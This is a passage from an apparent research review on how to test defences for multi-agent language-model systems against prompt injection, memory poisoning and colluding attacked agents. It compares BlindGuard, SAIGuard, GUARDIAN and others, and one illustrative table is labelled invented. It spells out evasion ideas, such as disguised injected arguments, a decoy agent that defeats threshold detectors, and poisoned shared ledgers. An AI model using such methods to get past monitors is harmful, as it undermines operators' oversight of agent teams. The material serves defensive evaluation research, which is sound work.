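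## Do the results hold against adaptive attackers and in deployed systems?

With larger samples, researchers could rank the defences more precisely against the scripted attacks in these papers. But a real attacker can choose a different attack for each defence, so that ranking may not hold outside the tests.

Two ideas of fairness conflict here. To an experimenter, a fair comparison gives every defence the same attack, so that any difference in the results comes from the defences. To a security engineer, a defence is only as good as its result against the best attack on it, and the best attack on one defence may be useless against another. If H(d, a) is the attack success rate (ASR) when attack a meets defence d, the published tables compare H(d, a₀) for one fixed attack a₀. An operator would rather know

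S(d, B) = max H(d, a), over every attack a that an attacker can find with effort B.

In the published tests, the attacks also came before the defences, which reverses the usual order. Wang and colleagues wrote their attack prompts in early 2025, and Miao and colleagues reused the prompt structures to test BlindGuard. The designers of later defences therefore knew the attacks in advance, and the attacks were not tailored to their defences. An attacker on a deployed system can read the paper describing a defence and run its released code before writing an attack.

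### Equal effort instead of an identical attack

One way to reconcile the two ideas is to give the attacker equal resources against each defence but let the attack differ. The attacker would get the same kind of information about each defence, for example its published description and a working copy, but not its exact threshold. The attacker would also get the same number of trial runs against each defence, the same language model for writing attacks, and the same number of agents to corrupt in the same positions. After the trial runs, the experimenter would freeze each attack and test it on new questions.

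*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark for the security of language-model agents, includes several of these features. It has 21 test scenarios and 10 separate development scenarios, and it generates attacks live against each defender, with a budget the experimenter can change. In 945 such contests between current models, defenders had weaknesses that were specific to particular scenarios and recurred when the contests were repeated.

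The benchmark can also replay a recorded attack against the original target, to check whether its success was luck, or against another target, to check whether it transfers. Replaying attacks would also work for testing defences of agent teams. The ASR figures in this table are invented.

| Attack developed against | Tested on defence P | Tested on defence Q |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10 | 20 |
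| Defence P | 40 | 18 |
| Defence Q | 15 | 24 |

Q is the safer choice, although P looks twice as good in the first row, which corresponds to the published comparisons. An attacker who prepares for P achieves 40%, while one who prepares for Q achieves only 24%. The attack prepared for P does no special damage to Q, which suggests that it exploits a weakness specific to P.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a success rate of 5% per attempt, the attacker has a 40% chance after 10 attempts and 79% after 30. With 15%, the chances are 80% and 99%. The attacker with the higher rate is three times as likely to succeed in a single attempt, but only about a quarter more likely to succeed within 30. Real attempts are less independent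 than this, and an operator may notice the failed ones, so a test should also record how many alarms the attacker set off before succeeding.

Even with equal effort, the result depends on the attacker's skill, and the same effort may be more effective against one type of defence than another. Researchers who attack their own defence also have little reason to try hard. As a positive control, the same attacker, with the same budget, should first be able to defeat a simple detector, such as one that compares untrained embeddings. If it can't, its failure against a new defence is weak evidence that the defence is strong.

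Testing against an adaptive attacker takes a manageable amount of time. If the attacker may try 100 versions of an attack on 20 development questions each, testing one defence on one topology takes about 19 hours at the 0.56 minutes per question measured with BlindGuard. The runs can proceed in parallel.

### BlindGuard against a disguised attacker

Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard against one adaptive attack. They rewrote the prompt injection for CSQA so that an attacked agent's argument for the wrong answer would resemble an honest agent's reasoning. The table compares the results, in per cent, with those for the ordinary attack.

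| Topology | Ordinary attack, AUC | Adaptive attack, AUC | Ordinary attack, ASR | Adaptive attack, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 80.00 | 76.94 | 23.67 | 21.36 |
| Tree | 74.67 | 76.00 | 24.00 | 27.67 |
| Star | 85.78 | 83.56 | 22.00 | 20.67 |
| Random | 75.11 | 77.77 | 30.00 | 21.33 |

Average AUC hardly changed, from 78.9% to 78.6%. Miao and colleagues conclude that BlindGuard can isolate attackers even when their replies are close in meaning to honest ones.

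The ASR figures make this less reassuring, because the adaptive attack did less harm than the ordinary one on three of the four topologies. An attacker who had both prompts would use the disguised one only on the tree. With the more harmful attack on each topology, the average ASR is 25.8%, compared with 24.9% for the ordinary attack and 22.8% for the adaptive one. The 25.8% figure is the best available estimate of S(d, B) for BlindGuard, but it assumes the attacker has only these two prompts.

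The table in the BlindGuard paper has no row for an undefended team, so we can't tell whether BlindGuard stopped the disguised attackers or their arguments were less convincing. An argument modelled on the reasoning for the right answer might even lead some readers to that answer. The table also has no rows for other defences, so we can't tell whether BlindGuard resists disguise better than TAM or a one-line rule does.

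The attacker also made little effort. Miao and colleagues call the strategy simple and describe a single rewritten prompt, with no trial runs to learn from the detector's scores. In an appendix, they accept that an attacker who carefully keeps its replies close to normal ones may get past BlindGuard, and leave this problem for future work.

The "unknown attacks" in the BlindGuard paper's title are attacks that the detector was not trained on. The transfer from prompt injection to memory poisoning tests protection against these attacks, but not against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the detector.

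Shi and colleagues report no adaptive test of SAIGuard, and the only limitation they list is that it handles text but not images, audio or video. Its very low attack success rate was measured against attackers who did not try to evade it. A sensible first adaptive test would be a message that disturbs the team as a whole without disturbing any single agent much, since the published pseudocode lets such messages through.

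### A decoy among the attackers

In a second test, which included the other defences, Miao and colleagues let the attackers collude. One attacked agent drew attention to itself by writing something irrelevant, while the others argued more quietly for the wrong answer. The table gives ASR (%) on CSQA after three rounds for three of the topologies.

| Defence | Chain | Star | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
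| None | 31.8 | 35.7 | 30.8 |
| DOMINANT | 22.7 | 22.7 | 27.8 |
| PREM | 21.7 | 26.7 | 23.0 |
| TAM | 21.4 | 21.4 | 25.1 |
| G-Safeguard | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| BlindGuard | 19.3 | 17.3 | 17.6 |

BlindGuard had the lowest ASR on all three topologies, although G-Safeguard had beaten it on all three under the ordinary attack. Miao and colleagues explain that a detector trained on labelled attacks gives too much weight to conspicuous attackers, so a decoy can mislead it. But G-Safeguard's ASR rose by only 0.7 points on each topology, and the order changed mainly because BlindGuard's fell by 4.4 to 12.4 points. BlindGuard's lead over G-Safeguard is 0.7 to 2.7 points, which is less than one standard error if each figure is based on 300 answers.

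Collusion also made the attack weaker. In undefended teams, the attack success rate fell from 42.33% to 31.8% on the chain and from 50.33% to 35.7% on the star. An agent that begins with an irrelevant remark probably persuades fewer of its teammates.

The decoy is nearly useless against a fixed budget of three flags. It is itself an attacker, so flagging it is correct, and two flags remain for the two quiet attackers. If the decoy is equally unlike every other agent, it also doesn't change the quiet attackers' rank under BlindGuard's formula, because it lowers every other agent's average similarity by the same amount.

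A decoy could do much more damage to a defence that uses a threshold. Suppose the honest agents have an anomaly score of −0.75 and the quiet attackers −0.60, and that the defence rescales each team's scores to run from 0 to 1 and flags anything above 0.5. With three quiet attackers, the honest agents score 0 and the attackers 1, so the defence catches all three. If one attacker becomes a decoy with a score of −0.20, its rescaled score is 1 and the quiet attackers' scores drop to 0.27, so the defence catches only the decoy. Nobody has published this test, although an operator who doesn't know the number of attackers would need its result more than the result of a test with a fixed budget.

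### Channels that change during a run

In most published comparisons, eight agents answer questions or read simulated tool results over links that stay fixed unless a defence cuts them. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some working frameworks pass a task around in a fixed order, but that in others a central orchestrator decides during the run which agent or tool to use next, so the path can differ each time. Microsoft's Magentic-One adds a ledger, a shared record in which the agents store plans and results.

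When an orchestrator chooses which agents to call, an experimenter can't give every defence the same topology, because the topology is partly a result of the run. If a defence replaces one message, the orchestrator may call a different agent next. He et al. distinguish a static graph of all permitted interactions from a dynamic graph of those that took place. A fair test could use the same static graph, task, tools and starting tool state for every defence, and treat the dynamic graph as an outcome.

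A ledger also makes isolation harder. A one-way chain of eight agents has seven links. If every agent can also read what the others write in a ledger, there are 56 routes from one agent to another, and a single false entry can reach the other seven agents at once. Cutting the attacker's outgoing links leaves the entry in place, so the defence would also have to remove it and correct any plans that depend on it. He et al. warn that a false entry may cause no visible problem until much later in the task.

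Their own defence represents tools as well as agents as nodes, and uses a language model to monitor the run and intervene. They tested it on an email assistant and Magentic-One. Two case studies can show that such a monitor works in a real framework, but not how often it fails or whether it outperforms BlindGuard.

### Late attacks and wrong majorities

In these comparisons, the experimenter usually corrupts three agents before the first message, but a deployed agent may behave normally for hours before it opens a poisoned document. A detector that learned what normal conversations look like should cope with this in principle, but the published tests don't show how quickly it would react.

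They also guarantee an honest majority at the start, which several detectors need. In the idealised team of five honest agents and three attackers described earlier, an honest agent's mean similarity to the others is 4/7 and an attacker's is 2/7. With four of each, both means are 3/7, and the detector does no better than chance. With five attackers and three honest agents, the original means are reversed, and a detector that flags the three most unusual agents flags all the honest ones.

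An attacker doesn't have to compromise five agents separately to get such a majority. Agents that share a ledger or search the same website may all read the same poisoned text, and if they run on the same model, they are likely to react similarly. Even in the benchmark, a wrong majority can form within three rounds. In an undefended star under prompt injection, about half of the five honest agents ended with a wrong answer, which brought the total, including the three attackers, to between five and six of eight. BlindGuard avoids the problem by acting after the first replies, but a monitor that checks the team only occasionally might treat the honest agents that are still correct as the anomaly.

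The credibility scores of Ebrahimi and colleagues can work even when most agents are attackers, because the scores are based on each agent's record on earlier questions.

### Longer tasks and stronger models

Tests with only three rounds of messages also fail to show how false alarms accumulate over repeated checks. SAIGuard's threshold rule gives a favourable estimate of false alarms in 1.2% of clean checks. At that rate, about 3.5% of clean teams would have a false alarm over three rounds. Over 200 rounds, the figure would be 91% if the checks were independent, so an error rate that hardly matters for a multiple-choice question could interrupt almost every long project.

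A defence's mistakes can also do more harm in long tasks. Wrongly isolating an agent during a CSQA question does little harm, since its teammates can answer without it. If the agent has spent two hours testing a program, its teammates may have no other source for the results. However, a long task also gives a defence more text from each agent, which might make a persistent attacker easier to recognise.

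The language models Shi and colleagues used (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-30B-A3B) are also old, and none is a leading model in late 2026. Stronger models may know the answers to benchmark questions too well for a teammate to mislead them, so ASR could fall without any defence. But stronger attackers should also find it easier to write false arguments that look like honest replies. The backbones already tested differ widely, which is a good reason not to guess which effect would be larger.

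### GUARDIAN as a test outside the four templates

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) uses a different set-up from the G-Safeguard family. Teams of agents, usually four and at most seven, debate a question. The tests cover one attacked agent, altered messages and hallucination (false statements an agent makes up without any attacker).

GUARDIAN represents every agent in every round as a separate node, with edges from one round to the next. One network summarises each round's graph, and a second combines the summaries over time. Two decoders then reconstruct what the agents wrote and how they were linked, and GUARDIAN removes the agent with the largest reconstruction error from later rounds.

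The detector does not need clean conversations collected in advance, because it trains on the debate as it proceeds and leaves out agents it has already removed. However, an attacker who is active from the first round influences what the detector learns to treat as normal.

The published call counts suggest that GUARDIAN can remove agents freely. When four agents wrote biographies, runs averaged exactly 9.00 language-model calls with each of the three models in the main tests, which is what three rounds with four, three and two agents would require. The average was the same without an attacker. In a worked example from Zhou and colleagues, GUARDIAN removed the attacker and then an agent that had hallucinated, and the remaining two agreed on the right answer. In a team of specialists, the same policy could remove half of the skills the team needs.

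The GUARDIAN paper's comparison also shows how much protection an ordinary framework can provide. The table gives accuracy when one agent is attacked, averaged over three tasks (MMLU, the mathematics set MATH and the fact-checking set FEVER) and three models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

| System | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain debate | 41.3 |
| Debate with an inspector agent | 36.0 |
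| DyLAN | 55.5 |
| GUARDIAN | 58.7 |

DyLAN selects agents while the team works and stops early when they agree. Although it isn't a security method, it achieved about four fifths of GUARDIAN's gain over plain debate. A defence that looks impressive in a simple debate may therefore add little to a framework that already selects its agents well. The inspector, an extra agent that checks messages and rewrites suspicious ones, made the team less accurate than no defence.

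GUARDIAN did not perform consistently across team sizes on every task, although Zhou and colleagues describe its performance as consistent. On MATH with GPT-3.5-turbo and no attacker, its accuracy fell from 56.2% with four agents to 45.5% with seven. Over the same range, the accuracy of a simpler version that used only the current round rose from 49.3% to 53.2%. Each test used 100 questions, so part of the difference may be chance, but the result is a reason for caution in applying GUARDIAN to larger teams.

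The GUARDIAN experiments didn't include G-Safeguard or BlindGuard, and the BlindGuard and SAIGuard comparisons left out GUARDIAN, so these results don't show how GUARDIAN ranks against the other defences. They do broaden the evidence that graph-based detection can help a team of agents. Like most of the other tests, the GUARDIAN experiments are limited in that the agents on a task have no distinct roles and answer benchmark questions.

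### Broader benchmarks in 2026

Newer benchmarks cover more of the conditions that deployed multi-agent systems face. According to the survey *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), the multi-agent benchmark TAMAS has 300 adversarial tasks and 100 harmless ones. It covers five scenarios, six types of attack, 211 tools and three ways of organising the agents, and its original evaluation included ten language models.

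The harmless tasks are especially useful for comparing defences. If a defence caused no failures in 100 such tasks, we could be 95% confident that its true failure rate was below about 3%. With the 60 clean questions that the BlindGuard test apparently used, that upper limit would be 4.9%.

*MAS-Guard* (2026) already uses this kind of test for its defence. It uses TAMAS and three other multi-agent benchmarks, which cover altered communication, leaks of private data and unsafe delegation across varied topologies, plus two benchmarks for attacks on single agents. It also checks whether the defence impairs ordinary work and whether the results hold for other backbone models and types of attack.

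Benchmarks alone won't produce a better ranking of defences if researchers use them mainly to demonstrate attacks. *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, identifies 44 whose main contribution is an evaluation. Of these, 42 test an attack or failure, but only 16 of those also test a defence.

Running BlindGuard, XG-Guard and SAIGuard on TAMAS would be a useful next step. All three learn from clean conversations, so the experimenter would need clean records from each way of organising the team. The detectors would also need a rule for handling tool calls, which are often short pieces of code that look nothing like an honest agent's argument.

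### Controlled tests as a first stage

Despite these objections, simple simulated teams make it easier to find out why a defence failed. In a working framework, the cause might be the detector, the orchestrator, a tool or the model. An experimenter with eight simulated agents and a saved topology can change one of these at a time. The survey *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which controlled benchmarks make results reproducible, end-to-end frameworks make them realistic, and targeted assessments cover new threats as they appear.

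Simple tests also need few resources, so they can eliminate weak defences early. If a detector can't find three scripted attackers even when given the number of attackers, it probably won't find an unknown number who are trying to hide. Poor results should therefore carry over to deployment more reliably than good ones, although a detector that fails because of the graph it was given may be worth retesting with a different graph.

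In the existing tests, BlindGuard finds more of the scripted persuasive attackers than TAM does, and comparing an agent with the whole team works better on these templates than comparing it only with its neighbours. Replacing a malicious prompt can also make an attacked agent useful again in these tests, if the operator has a benign prompt.

Miao and colleagues go further and say that BlindGuard can be safely deployed without significantly disrupting normal work. Their evidence is accuracy on clean CSQA questions, which a single agent can usually answer alone. Their limitations section is more cautious. It calls for tests in open-world settings and presents BlindGuard as one layer beside preventive methods. BlindGuard then wouldn't have to stop every adaptive attack by itself, but the experimenter would have to let the attacker prepare for all the layers together. Attacks that get past the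 first layer may also be hard for the second to detect, so multiplying the layers' separate failure rates could make the combination look much safer than it is.
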